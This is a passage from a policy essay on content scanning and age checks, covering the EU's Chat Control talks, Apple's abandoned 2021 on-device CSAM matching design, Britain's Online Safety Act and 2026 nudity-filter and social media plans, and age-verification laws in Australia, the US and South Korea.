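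A German diplomatic cable of 18 November 2026, which the press obtained, describes the governments' positions, and *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) summarises it in English. At least nine countries wanted to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming. Several others wanted to leave out grooming, and some wanted to allow searches for known images only. Parliament's negotiators also wanted to limit searches to known images, and to specific users, with prior approval.

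Child-protection groups mostly support the wider version. A coalition of children's rights advocates, quoted by the network Eurochild, called for a permanent legal basis covering every form of abuse, including grooming. The Internet Watch Foundation has defended matching against known images as effective and respectful of privacy. On 2 December, the foundation told the Irish government, which is chairing the Council's meetings, that children were at risk unless negotiators reached agreement "without delay" (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). These groups reasonably object to the repeated deadlines, because a company is less likely to invest in detection if the law permitting it may lapse again.

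According to the cable, governments made a similar point. The Commission's representative said that legal uncertainty kept some providers from searching widely across the EU. Spain's representative cited more than 1,000 abuse videos that Spanish organisations had found on TikTok. France and Hungary refused to give up grooming detection. France described the exclusion of encrypted messages as a concession and said Parliament should now make one in return.

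Many computer scientists oppose scanning for anything other than known images, especially on encrypted services. In September 2025, nearly 500 researchers from 34 countries signed a letter against an earlier draft, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*. They wrote that no algorithm could detect unknown CSAM without many errors, and that all known methods were "fundamentally susceptible to evasion", as CyberInsider quoted them. Before the governments' December meeting, nearly 600 scientists signed another letter, which Breyer (2026) describes in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* as a call to abandon indiscriminate scanning.

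The scientists' argument about errors is convincing for new images and grooming, as the Microsoft example shows. It is much weaker against hash matching on unencrypted services, where the objection is mainly legal. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens in Parliament, argues that any law permitting mass surveillance would fail in court. The German Bar Association adds that scanning people's messages without suspicion does not become lawful just because the provider does it voluntarily. The Court of Justice's rulings on phone records give them some support. However, the court has allowed broader measures where the intrusion was less serious, and a hash check reveals far less about most people than two years of location data.

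### The position in December 2026

The sixth round of talks ended in late September without agreement on private chats, according to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026). The November cable then showed that the Irish presidency was considering bypassing Parliament's negotiators and approaching the leaders of its political groups. The presidency reportedly denied having contacted the leaders.

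Encryption is also in dispute again. In June the negotiators provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law. But according to the German Bar Association, Ireland has now proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports the association's warning that this could lead to client-side scanning. Negotiators are also discussing a deal that would keep voluntary scanning and add detection orders. Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German digital rights group, called that idea ridiculous because it would adopt both mass and targeted scanning instead of choosing between them.

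The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss their mandate, and the next negotiation with Parliament is set for 8 December. If the talks fail, the temporary law stays in force until April 2028. If they succeed on the Council's terms, voluntary scanning of all users will become permanent. In July, legislators defended the exception as proportionate partly because it was "temporary and strictly limited", an argument that would no longer apply. That month they also ordered a new evaluation of the exception's proportionality, which the Commission does not have to deliver until early 2028.

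## Scanning on personal devices: Apple's 2021 plan and Britain's nudity-blocking law

The EU's temporary law seems to rule out client-side scanning of encrypted messages, but Apple had already designed a system for checking photos on the device. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones and iPads would compare photos with known CSAM before uploading them to iCloud Photos, its online photo library. Other companies ran such checks on their own servers. Apple said checking photos on the device was more private because it would learn nothing about those that did not match.

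### How Apple's system would have worked

Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) describes how a phone would check photos before uploading them. Before uploading a photo of a woman's dog, for example, her phone would calculate the photo's perceptual hash with a program called NeuralHash and compare it with an encrypted list of CSAM hashes stored in the operating system. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection would hide both the list and the result from the phone, so neither she nor anyone who examined the phone could tell whether the photo matched.

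The phone puts the result, the hash and a low-resolution copy of the photo into an encrypted "safety voucher" and uploads it with the photo. Apple can never open the voucher for the dog photo. It can open the vouchers for matching photos only after the account has passed a set number of matches. This limit relies on threshold secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces. With a threshold of ten, Apple could rebuild the key from any ten pieces but would learn nothing from nine. The phone also uploads dummy vouchers so Apple cannot count the matches in an account below the threshold.

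Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's servers would check the low-resolution copies with a different hash, and an employee would then look at them. If they showed CSAM, Apple would close the account and report the user to NCMEC, the American clearing house.

Apple planned to start with a threshold of 30 matches. In its security review, Apple (2021) reported three false matches in a test on 100 million innocent photos. To be safe, it assumed a rate of one in a million and chose a threshold that would keep the chance of wrongly flagging any account below one in a trillion. At the assumed rate, someone with 100,000 photos would average 0.1 false matches, so reaching 30 by accident would be almost impossible. That holds only if the errors are independent, but people take many nearly identical pictures, which could produce false matches together. The second hash and the employee were there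 to catch such mistakes.

### Apple's answer to government demands

Critics immediately asked what Apple would do if a government wanted other pictures added to the list. The company replied in an FAQ that it would "refuse any such demands", as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Apple Publishes FAQ for Their New Child Safety Features (PDF)* (2021).

Apple soon added safeguards to its promise. The list would contain only hashes that child safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied, whereas Apple had earlier named only NCMEC, according to ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism*. Every iPhone in the world would carry the same list, and users could check theirs against a fingerprint that Apple published. Even if a government got a photo of a protest onto the lists of two countries, Apple's employees would see that it was not CSAM and would report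 nobody, unless the government coerced them too.

### *Bugs in our Pockets*

In October 2021 fourteen computer scientists and security experts, several of whom had written *Keys Under Doormats*, published a long reply, *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). They praised Apple for publishing its design and assigning top engineers to it, but concluded that the system was still not safe.

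They mainly objected that Apple's safeguards were policies, which Apple could change or a government could force it to change. Apple could lower the threshold, accept a list from one country, or scan photos that the user never meant to upload. They also pointed out that the two-country rule works only if the governments do not cooperate, and asked what Apple would do with a list from Russia and Belarus. Apple had given way to governments before, moving its Chinese customers' iCloud data to data centres run by a state-owned company and removing an opposition voting app from its Russian store.

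Secrecy makes such changes harder to detect. Because CSAM is illegal to possess, the public cannot inspect the pictures behind the hashes, and auditors have to trust the organisations that supplied the hashes. Researchers had also recovered an early version of NeuralHash from Apple's software and published tools for making pictures with matching hashes. Someone could use these tools to make innocent-looking pictures that the system would flag, then send them to an enemy, although Apple's later checks might well prevent the enemy from being reported.

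Abelson and colleagues cite the Chinese program Green Dam as a historical warning. The government ordered PC makers to supply it from 2009, but postponed the order before it took effect and later dropped it for home computers. The authorities advertised Green Dam as a pornography filter, but Abelson and colleagues note that it also searched for and reported political terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement. Its bugs let any website the user visited take over the computer. Green Dam is a better example of a hidden purpose than of scope creep, because the political terms were there from the start.

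The paper is less convincing when it describes client-side scanning as a search of everything on the phone. Apple's published design checked only photos being uploaded to its servers, and other companies would have scanned such uploads on their own servers anyway. The design was dangerous because Apple could have extended it to the rest of the phone with few changes.

### Why Apple abandoned the plan

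Apple delayed the launch in September 2021 and dropped the plan in December 2022. It explained its reasons at length in an August 2023 letter to Sarah Gardner of the Heat Initiative, a group campaigning for Apple to detect CSAM in iCloud. Apple (2023) wrote that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new ways to break in, and that other companies' systems had caught innocent parents who shared pictures of their babies. It also warned that scanning for one kind of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance" and asked how users could be sure nobody had reconfigured the tool to look for political or religious activity.

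In 2021 Apple had answered that question by saying it would rely on auditors and its own refusal. It now agreed with its critics. Gardner believed the system would have removed millions of abuse images and videos from iCloud. But dropping the system also meant that Apple, unlike BT with Cleanfeed, had no working filter that a court could order it to use for something else.

### Section 121 of the Online Safety Act

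Britain passed a law in 2023 that could bring a similar system back. Section 121 of the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order an online service to use "accredited technology" to find CSAM in both private messages and public posts. For terrorist content, the power covers only public posts. Ofcom can also order a service to do its best to develop or obtain suitable technology. On an end-to-end encrypted service, checking messages would in practice require client-side scanning.

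Under the Act, Ofcom must consider the order necessary and proportionate and must first get a report from an independent expert. An order to use a technology can last no more than three years, and the technology must meet minimum accuracy standards that a minister has approved. After Signal and WhatsApp threatened to leave the country, the minister Stephen Parkinson told the House of Lords in September 2023 that Ofcom could issue an order only where technically feasible. That assurance calmed the dispute, but the words "technically feasible" are not in the section.

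Ofcom consulted on the accuracy standards from December 2024 to March 2025. By the end of 2025 it had not used the power, because it still had no approved standards for accreditation.

### The British plan of 2026

In June 2026 the UK government turned from regulating online services to regulating phones and tablets. On 8 June Keir Starmer, then prime minister, gave Apple and Google three months to make these devices detect nude images and block them for children, according to the government's *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images*. If the companies did not comply, the government would legislate, with fines for companies and possibly criminal liability for their executives.

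Apple already had a filter it could extend. In 2021, alongside its CSAM plan, it had announced a feature in Messages that warned children about nude pictures if a parent turned it on. By 2026 the feature was on by default in Britain for anyone Apple had not verified as an adult, but it did not cover the camera, search or most other companies' apps.

The two companies offered further changes, but on 8 September Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, told the House of Commons that these "do not meet the scale of this crisis", according to Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026). She promised a new act of Parliament, and said the government would also require apps that children use to block nudity. The next day the UK government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* set out three principles:

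- It must be impossible for anyone under 18 to take, view or send nude images with any feature of the device, including the camera and third-party apps.
- The filter must be on by default, so that parents do not have to do anything.
- The only way to switch it off should be for an adult to prove their age through a "robust" check.

Under the third principle, the filter also applies to adults who cannot or will not prove their age. The plan covers phones and tablets people already own, as well as new ones.

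The government had not introduced a bill by mid-November. Nandy gave no date for the bill and said she would reconsider the need for legislation if the companies acted first. The Next Web's *UK will legislate to make Apple and Google block nude images* reported that ministers had not settled which devices the law would cover.

Some members of Parliament want to go further. Lord Nash, a Conservative, and Jess Phillips, a Labour MP and former safeguarding minister, lead a cross-party campaign to require every phone and tablet, including those of verified adults, to recognise and block CSAM (Bergmann, *Großbritannien*, 2026). If the government does not adopt the idea, Nash plans to propose it as an amendment to a forthcoming national security bill. His similar attempts in the Lords have failed. In a speech in March, he argued that the technology to block such images on the device was already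 available (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026).

### Blocking and reporting

These measures differ most in what happens after the software finds something.

| Measure | Whose content it checks | What it looks for | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's 2021 plan | Anyone uploading to iCloud Photos | Known CSAM | After about 30 matches and a human review, a report to NCMEC |
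| Section 121 | Users of a service that Ofcom names | CSAM, and terrorist content in public posts | The service removes it or stops people seeing it |
| Government plan of 2026 | Everyone who has not proved they are an adult | Nudity | The device blocks the picture |
| Nash and Phillips's proposal | Everyone | CSAM, including AI-generated images | The device blocks the picture |

A filter that only blocks can tolerate far more mistakes than one that reports. According to Bergmann, German federal police found that almost half of the roughly 206,000 reports they received from the United States in 2024 had no criminal relevance. Each of those reports had given the police a person's details. If a nudity filter makes the same kind of mistake, a teenager cannot open a picture of Michelangelo's *David*. That is annoying, and blocking a picture meant for a doctor could be worse, but neither mistake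 puts anyone under suspicion.

The government says companies must not collect any data through the filter. If the law enforces that, most of the objections about police searches no longer apply. The age check raises a separate concern, because an adult may have to give someone personal information to get full use of a phone.

### The evidence for a filter

The government's main concern is that abusers persuade or force children to photograph themselves, then use the pictures for blackmail. The Internet Watch Foundation's Report Remove service, which helps children get such pictures taken down, received 19 reports of sexual extortion in 2022 and 394 in 2025. It received more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Part of the rise may be because more children know about the service, but the rise is too steep to dismiss.

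Ministers also rely on the foundation's figure of 91% for 2024. According to the press release, 91% of reports of online abuse contained pictures children had made themselves. Nandy told the Commons that children had made 91% of the images, which is a different claim because one report can cover many images. Hansard marks a correction at that point. Kerry Smith, the foundation's chief executive, says that much of the material children make themselves results from grooming, coercion or manipulation.

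A filter in the camera could stop this kind of abuse before it starts, which neither hash matching nor a police investigation can do. It would also leave encryption intact. But it would not stop an adult from photographing a child with his own phone, or from using AI to make a nude picture out of an ordinary one. IWF's *On-device nudity detection has ‘powerful role to play’* (2026) supports the filter as one of several measures.

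### Objections to the plan

CyberInsider reported that Signal, the encrypted messaging service, called the plan mass surveillance and warned that later governments could make the filter look for other material. Mullvad, a VPN provider, added that phones might have to stop their owners from installing another operating system, since that would let them remove the filter. This seems right if the government means "impossible" literally, and the restriction would affect people with no interest in nude pictures.

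Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, was less hostile to client-side scanning. He called it "the least evil approach", but accepted that it creates an infrastructure for scanning messages.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, objects to the loss of anonymity and to the government deciding for every family what counts as explicit. Its *UK's Latest Online Safety Proposal Would Further Erode Privacy and Free Speech* (2026) proposes a "child mode" that a parent could lock before handing over the phone, so that adults would not have to prove their age.

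A court applying the necessity test would consider this kind of alternative. The government can reply that child mode would not work as well, because it does nothing for children whose parents never turn it on, and they may be the children most at risk. Shops could perhaps turn it on when they sell a phone for a child, but that would miss second-hand phones. If the court accepted the government's reply, it would still have to weigh the extra protection against the burden on millions of adults.

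### What it would take to widen the filter

Apple or Google could easily train the filter to recognise another type of picture and send out the new version in a routine update. Making the filter report people would take a further change, because the phone would have to send the result to someone. Outside researchers might spot the new connection, but they would find it harder to tell from the model which pictures it had been trained to recognise. Owners would probably notice if their phones began to hide photos of a demonstration, but silent reporting could go undetected for years.

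How much the law would have to change to extend the scanning depends on a bill that has not been published. If the act defines nudity and forbids phones from sending results anywhere, a government would need a new act to go further. If it lets a minister add categories by order, Parliament might barely discuss the change. Abelson and colleagues thought that Britain could already order companies to retarget scanning systems under existing law. The most likely means is a secret technical capability notice, but such notices exist to carry out warrants, and using one to search every phone in the country would stretch that purpose considerably.

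Apple's nudity filter has expanded since it began as an option for parents in one app. By 2023 it was on by default for children's accounts and covered video, AirDrop file transfers and FaceTime messages, and Apple had offered it to other developers. With this year's iOS 27, it is on for all accounts under 18. The British plan would extend it to the camera, every app and unverified adults. The filter has always been designed to detect only nudity, and Apple says it does not receive the pictures. Critics therefore have good evidence that these filters spread to more people and more parts of the phone, but much less evidence that a democratic government will use them against political material.

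Nash and Phillips's proposal would probably create the strongest pressure to make phones report what they block. When a child's phone blocks a nude selfie, the child is usually the person who needs protection, and there may be no offender to identify. But when an adult's phone blocks CSAM, it has detected a likely crime. After the first murder or rape by someone whose phone had blocked hundreds of such pictures, ministers would find it very hard to explain why no one had been alerted.

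A company with a working filter would also find it harder to resist claims that it should block other material. Abelson and colleagues expected courts to order the blocking of intimate pictures shared without consent, and copyright owners to seek similar orders. That fear is reasonable after *Newzbin2*, though a British court would first need a legal power to make such orders against phone makers.

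### 3D printers and gun designs

American states have proposed a similar duty for 3D printers, another general-purpose machine. In January 2026 Kathy Hochul, the governor of New York, proposed requiring 3D printers sold in the state to include technology to block the printing of guns and gun parts. Legislators in Washington State introduced a bill with the same aim that month, and legislators in California did so in February. As of February all three were still proposals. Their sponsors want to stop people from making guns at home that the police cannot trace because they have no serial number.

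Many photocopiers refuse to copy banknotes, which Abelson and colleagues cite as an example of a system built for one specific purpose. The machines can do this because central banks print patterns on the notes for them to recognise. This precedent is harder to apply to 3D printers, because gun parts have no such mark. The software would have to work out from the instructions for moving the nozzle whether the object was part of a pistol or a shelf bracket. Someone who wanted a gun could alter the shape slightly or print it in two halves to avoid detection.

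California's bill would make it an offence to disable the blocking software, which could catch hobbyists who install their own software for other reasons. Companies that sell spare parts would also have an interest in the list of forbidden shapes. A printer that can recognise a pistol frame can probably recognise a patented dishwasher hinge, and the hinge's manufacturer would have the same reason to ask for it to be blocked as the film studios had with Cleanfeed.

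## Age checks: from pornography to social media, VPNs and operating systems

Under the British plan for phones, adults would have to prove their age to switch off the nudity filter. Many websites already ask for such proof. In the second half of 2025, people in Britain completed more than 69 million age checks on 32 services, 23 times as many as in the previous six months, according to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026). Parliament first required these checks to keep children off pornography sites. The government now plans to extend them to social media, games and AI chatbots, and California will soon require operating systems to ask for a user's age.

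### How to check an age

The most direct method is to compare a passport or driving licence with a live picture of the person holding it. This establishes the person's exact age, but it gives whoever runs the check a name, a face and a document number. People without documents cannot use it. Love Ballymena's *UK social media ban* (2026) reports an estimate that about 150,000 British 16- and 17-year-olds have neither a passport nor a driving licence.

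Face estimation uses software trained on faces of known ages to guess a person's age from a selfie, so it does not require a document. The company can then delete the picture without learning who it shows. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested such software on visa photographs. The average error of the best program fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years in 2024, and errors were usually larger for women.

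An error of that size matters most near the legal age. Suppose a program is wrong by two years on average, and its estimates follow a bell curve around the true age. If a platform admits everyone the program estimates to be 16 or older, about one in five 14-year-olds will get in. Ofcom recommends setting a higher "challenge age", as shops do when they ask for identification from anyone who looks under 25. With a challenge age of 19, only about 2% of 14-year-olds would be admitted on the estimate alone, but about a third of 20-year-olds would have to prove their age some other way.

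Banks know their customers' dates of birth and, with a customer's consent, can give a website the yes or no it needs on whether the customer is old enough. A website can also check with a mobile network that a phone account has no adult-content filter, or ask for a credit card, which only adults can hold. Another method looks up where else someone has used an email address, such as with a mortgage lender. All of these methods depend on the right person using the account, phone or card.

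A parent can also enter an age once in a phone's operating system, which then passes an age band to each app. This reveals very little, but the accuracy of the age depends on the person who typed it in.

Cryptography can protect privacy even when the age comes from an official document. A government or bank issues a signed digital credential that contains a date of birth. When a website requests proof of age, the phone sends a mathematical proof that it holds a valid credential for someone over 18, without revealing the credential or the date of birth. In a well-designed system every proof is different, so two websites cannot tell that the same person visited both. Someone still has to inspect the document before the credential is issued, and a 15-year-old can still pass the check by borrowing an adult brother's phone.

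People mostly choose the quickest type of age check. Face estimation made up 68% of the checks completed on the pornography services that Ofcom studied between July and November 2025. Digital identity services, which let people reuse one check on several sites, made up 2%. One company dropped them after a week because users gave up partway through.

### Pornography checks, dropped and revived

The Digital Economy Act 2017 required commercial pornography sites to verify that their visitors were adults. Critics feared that companies would build records linking people's names to their sexual tastes, and the Act set no privacy standard for the checks beyond general data protection law. After several delays, the government set a start date of 15 July 2019, then discovered that it had failed to notify the European Commission as EU rules required. Ministers abandoned the scheme in October 2019.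 They did not need a vote in Parliament, because the Act let them decide when the checks would take effect.

The Online Safety Act 2023 went further by requiring services where users post material to keep children away from pornography and from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Services that do not ban such content must use "highly effective" age checks, so ticking a box that says "I am over 18" is no longer enough. The rules took effect in January 2025 for sites that publish their own pornography and in July 2025 for services that carry users' posts. Parliament debated and voted for this wider purpose, so the extension was made openly.

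The Act also has a review clause, which required Ofcom to report on how well the checks worked. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites had age checks, including all of the top ten, and another ten had blocked British visitors. Smaller sites were much less likely to comply.

### What the checks have achieved

Ofcom tracked the devices of a panel of children aged 8 to 14 between October 2025 and March 2026. In a month, 8% of them visited a pornography site, and half of those visited only sites with age checks. Most visits (87%) lasted under 30 seconds, which suggests that many children left when they met a check.

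Five children visited pornography sites both in this study and in an earlier one done before the checks began. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, though five children are far too few to measure the effect on a country. Four of the five also visited more pornography sites than before, perhaps looking for one they could get into. Across the whole panel, 47% of the pornography sites that children visited had no checks.

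The results were weaker elsewhere. The share of children who encountered harmful content online did not change, although some services reduced exposure to the worst kinds. In December 2025 about one in ten 15- to 17-year-olds still spent time on dating services that had age checks. Ofcom doubts the systems some social media companies use to infer users' ages from their activity. These systems may have missed large numbers of children.

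Children can evade the checks without much technical skill. In a survey by the charity Internet Matters, 32% of children admitted to bypassing one. The most common methods were entering a false date of birth, which 13% of those aged 9 to 16 had done, and borrowing someone else's account, which 9% had done. In a separate survey of children aged 11 to 17, Ofcom found that 5% had used a VPN in the previous six months to reach content or features meant for older people. The true figure could be higher, because children may not admit this to a researcher.

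The checks have also exposed people's documents. In October 2025 Discord, a chat service, announced that attackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents from the customer support system of a contractor that reviewed appeals about users' ages. Even a service that normally estimates age from faces may therefore collect documents from people it misjudges when they appeal. Refusing appeals would avoid this, but it would also shut out adults who look young. Ofcom found that many services offered no appeal.

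### The 2026 Act

In early 2026 the House of Lords tried to add two measures to a bill on children's welfare and schools. One would have led to a ban on providing VPNs to children, and the other to age checks that kept under-16s off social media. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the House of Commons rejected both on 9 March and that the government replaced them with an open-ended power to make regulations.

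The resulting *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* lets a minister make regulations requiring providers of any "specified" internet service to keep out children below a specified age, or to restrict particular features or hours of use. Their purpose must be to protect children from "a risk of harm". They can also make consequential changes to acts of Parliament. Both Houses must approve the regulations but cannot amend them.

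Open Rights Group's *MPs give ministers powers to restrict entire Internet* objected that ministers would not have to demonstrate harm and could restrict content they disliked for ideological reasons. The Act offers somewhat more protection than this suggests, because a court could quash regulations that a minister made for another purpose. But a minister can easily assert a risk of harm and need not publish evidence for it. Reed Smith's *UK government gains a faster route to regulation on online safety* advises companies that the government can now impose far-reaching requirements without primary legislation.

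The Act sets deadlines for using the power. Ministers had three months to report on their progress and then a year to lay the first regulations before Parliament. They also had to consider the responses to a public consultation. The deadlines make inaction less likely than it was in 2019, but the power has no expiry date, so no later Parliament has to vote to keep it or the restrictions made under it.

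| Measure | What it covers | Legal route |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Economy Act 2017 | Commercial pornography sites | Full act, but ministers never brought the checks into force |
| Online Safety Act 2023 | Pornography and content encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders | Full act, in force for children's protection in 2025 |
| Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 | Any internet service a minister specifies | Full act, which created the power |
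| Social media ban | Accounts for under-16s | Regulations under the 2026 Act |
| Limits on games and other services | Livestreaming by under-16s and contact with strangers | Further regulations, planned by May 2027 |
| Chatbot rules | Sexual features for under-18s and compulsory breaks | Further regulations, still to come |
| VPNs | No age restriction | None; ministers decided against it in July 2026 |

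### The ban on social media for under-16s

The government announced the ban in June 2026. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) says that 116,211 people, including more than 54,000 parents, took part in the consultation and related polls. Among parents who answered the consultation, 90% wanted a minimum age of at least 16. People who feel strongly are more likely to respond, but a government would still find that much support hard to ignore.

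Parents have a good reason to want a common rule. If only one family keeps a daughter off Instagram, she may miss what her friends are arranging, but this is less likely if the ban applies to everyone. Police leaders said the online world was not safe enough for children, and 90% of National Education Union members polled supported a minimum age of 16. Regulators also argue that companies had years to make their services safer and did too little.

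Children were less supportive. Only 19% of those who responded favoured a minimum age of 16 for all social media, although 66% wanted age limits on at least some sites. Some children said social media gave them support, especially gay and transgender teenagers who could not talk to their families.

The scientific evidence is also less clear than the political support. The government's expert panel found that the negative effects of social media were small on average across the population, though some high-risk young people suffered known harms. The department accepts that heavy use and poor mental health go together, but nobody has established which causes the other. Wellcome, a research charity, will fund independent studies of the ban's effects on tens of thousands of teenagers.

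A court applying the necessity test might ask whether limits on certain features would protect children just as well. The government tested several restrictions on about 300 teenagers for four weeks. Teenagers and their parents reported better sleep and concentration under a full social media ban, a limit of 15 minutes a day on each app and an overnight curfew. The curfew did the least damage to the teenagers' social lives. The trial was short and these results are self-reported, but they make a curfew a serious alternative if the aim is better sleep, even though it would do little to prevent grooming during the day.

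Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) examined how platforms could enforce the new limit. According to Stanciuc's *UK social media ban* (2026), Ofcom accepted documents, bank records, digital identity services and face estimation. It left out credit cards, mobile networks and email because those checks only show that someone is 18. Baker (2026), writing for the Open Rights Group, questioned why Ofcom also left out signals from operating systems, since these can be more private than giving data to each platform.

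Many adults will also have to prove their age. A platform may infer that the owner of an old account is an adult, but it will have to ask other users for proof. In the consultation, 81% of parents and 63% of respondents to the full questionnaire agreed that adults should complete more checks if this made children safer. The public was therefore consulted, despite complaints that it wasn't, but majority support does not help an adult who wants to discuss an illness or an abusive husband without showing anyone a passport.

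On 8 December 2026 ministers laid the first regulations before Parliament, and the ban is due to begin on 26 May 2027. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026) says the ban is expected to cover YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and eight other platforms, including Discord and Pinterest, which ministers had not previously named. Messaging apps and services mainly for education, health or music will remain open to children.

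### Games, chatbots and VPNs

The next regulations will stop under-16s from livestreaming and from communicating with strangers. The main concern is games. In one offender survey cited by the government, 41% of those who had sought contact with a child online said they first did so through an online game. A ban on social media alone could also push more of this contact into games.

These restrictions have already expanded. In June the government expected them to apply mainly to popular services that children use, particularly games. By December it planned to cover every service with the relevant features, unless a company could convince ministers that children could use those features safely. The new version is easier to enforce against unfamiliar apps, but small companies will have to argue for an exemption.

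The government will bar anyone under 18 from AI chatbot services that mainly offer sexual relationships. General-purpose chatbots can remain open to everyone, but users will have to prove they are adults to unlock sexually explicit features. The restriction is fairly narrow, since children can still use general-purpose chatbots for other things, such as help with algebra.

In its July response, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology added compulsory breaks for under-18s, to discourage long conversations and emotional dependence. Experts have yet to advise on how long or frequent the breaks should be. This rule may lead to many more age checks than the one on sexual features, because a chatbot company that doesn't know which users are under 18 must either interrupt everyone or find out who is.

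The same response rejected a ban or age limit on VPNs, which route traffic through another computer, so a user in Leeds can appear to be in Norway. Children use them for privacy as well as evasion, and an age check would require adults to identify themselves to a service they may have chosen for its anonymity. The children's charity NSPCC opposed a ban, saying it would remove these benefits without making children meaningfully safer. Ministers also heard that children might switch to riskier VPNs that ignored the law.

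The government has kept open the option of restricting VPNs, however. It asked Ofcom to study how platforms could detect VPN traffic, and said it would act if evasion became a significant problem. The 2026 Act covers internet services in general, so ministers could probably do so by regulation.

### Australia's ban

Australia's Parliament passed the first national ban of this kind in November 2024, and it took effect on 10 December 2025. Companies face fines of up to A$49.5 million if they fail to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalty.

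The Australian law has firmer limits than the British one. It fixes the age at 16, so raising it would take a new act, whereas a British minister can choose the age in regulations. Platforms may not make a government document the only way to prove age, and they must destroy information collected for an age check once they have used it for that purpose. The law also requires an independent review within two years of the ban taking effect.

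It still lets the minister exempt services through legislative rules. The government first promised to exempt YouTube, then included it in July 2025 on the advice of the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator. The reason was plausible, since children had reported seeing harmful content there, but the change brought one of the country's most popular websites under the ban without a new act.

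By mid-January 2026 companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, but one child may have several accounts and can open another. In its June statement, the British government acknowledged concerns that compliance remained low and research showing that many children who already used the platforms still had accounts. The number of accounts removed or restricted also does not show whether children are sleeping better, meeting fewer predators or simply watching videos without logging in.

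### American courts and states

American states, like Britain, first required age checks for pornography. A Texas law of 2023 requires them on commercial websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The US Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* in June 2025.

Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that a state's power to keep children from material that is obscene for them includes requiring visitors to prove their age. Adults' right to see the material does not include a right to avoid the check, he reasoned. Because the burden on adults was incidental, the Court applied "intermediate scrutiny", which required Texas to show only that the law advanced an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Texas did not have to choose the least restrictive method, such as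 filtering software on children's devices.

Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, argued for strict scrutiny because the law singled out speech by its content and made adults identify themselves to view it. She thought Texas might still win, but only if it showed that no less restrictive measure would work as well. Her test is close to the European necessity test, while the majority's gives legislators more freedom.

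The ruling does not automatically cover a social media ban. Texas was restricting material that children had no constitutional right to see, but most posts on social media are lawful for a 15-year-old to read. A state would therefore find it harder to justify requiring age checks before people can read about football or an election.

Utah extended its age-check rules to VPN users in a law signed in March 2026, with the VPN provisions due to take effect that May. The law treats a person in Utah as a local visitor even if a VPN makes them appear to be elsewhere. It also forbids the adult websites it covers from explaining how to use a VPN to avoid an age check. A website that cannot tell where a VPN user is may have to block all VPN users or check the age of every visitor, although the law does not ban VPNs. *Paxton* does not settle whether a state can forbid the explanations, which are speech.

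California's AB 1043, signed in October 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, places the duty on operating systems and app stores. When someone sets up a device, the operating system must ask for the user's age or date of birth, then tell apps which of four age bands the user is in: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or adult. Two other California laws are due to take effect on the same day, and *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect* (Alajaji, 2026) describes them as part of a wave of age-gating rules.

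The law does not require anyone to show a document, so users reveal much less than they do under the British methods. App developers may not pass the signal to others for unrelated purposes. Open-source systems are exempt, which spares volunteer developers whose software may have no user accounts and can be changed by its users anyway. The law's obvious weakness is that a child with his own laptop can claim to be 30.

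If many do, legislators may want to replace the typed age with a verified one. This would be technically easy because apps would already be set up to receive the signal, but people would then have to pass an identity check to use a computer instead of answering a question on a setup screen. California has not required this, but Ofcom has begun to ask what operating systems and app stores should do, and plans to report on app stores by January 2027.

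### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea went further than an age check in 2007, when it required large websites to verify the identity of anyone who posted on their message boards. The government wanted to reduce abuse and defamation after malicious comments prompted a public debate about suicides. Verified users could still post under a nickname. The rule first applied to sites with more than 300,000 daily visitors, and in 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000.

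YouTube responded by turning off uploads and comments for users who set their location to South Korea, though they could avoid this by choosing another country. In July 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, two popular Korean services. The rule gave companies a legal reason to keep identity records, but it was not solely to blame, because they also collected such data for other reasons.

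The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down in August 2012. The judges accepted that preventing abuse was a legitimate aim, but found no evidence that illegal posts had fallen significantly. Korean users had moved to foreign sites. Without the rule, the authorities could still trace offenders through IP addresses or order unlawful posts removed. The rule also discouraged lawful speech and exposed people's data to theft. The court concluded that the rule's modest benefits did not justify treating every user as a potential offender.

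An age check can be much less intrusive, because a website only needs to know that a user is old enough. The Korean ruling is therefore a stronger argument against compulsory document checks than against cryptographic proofs or age bands. The ruling also took five years, and it left in place a separate law that required real names for comments on news sites during election campaigns. The court struck that law down in 2021.

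## AI chips and cloud computing: from military export controls to checks on users

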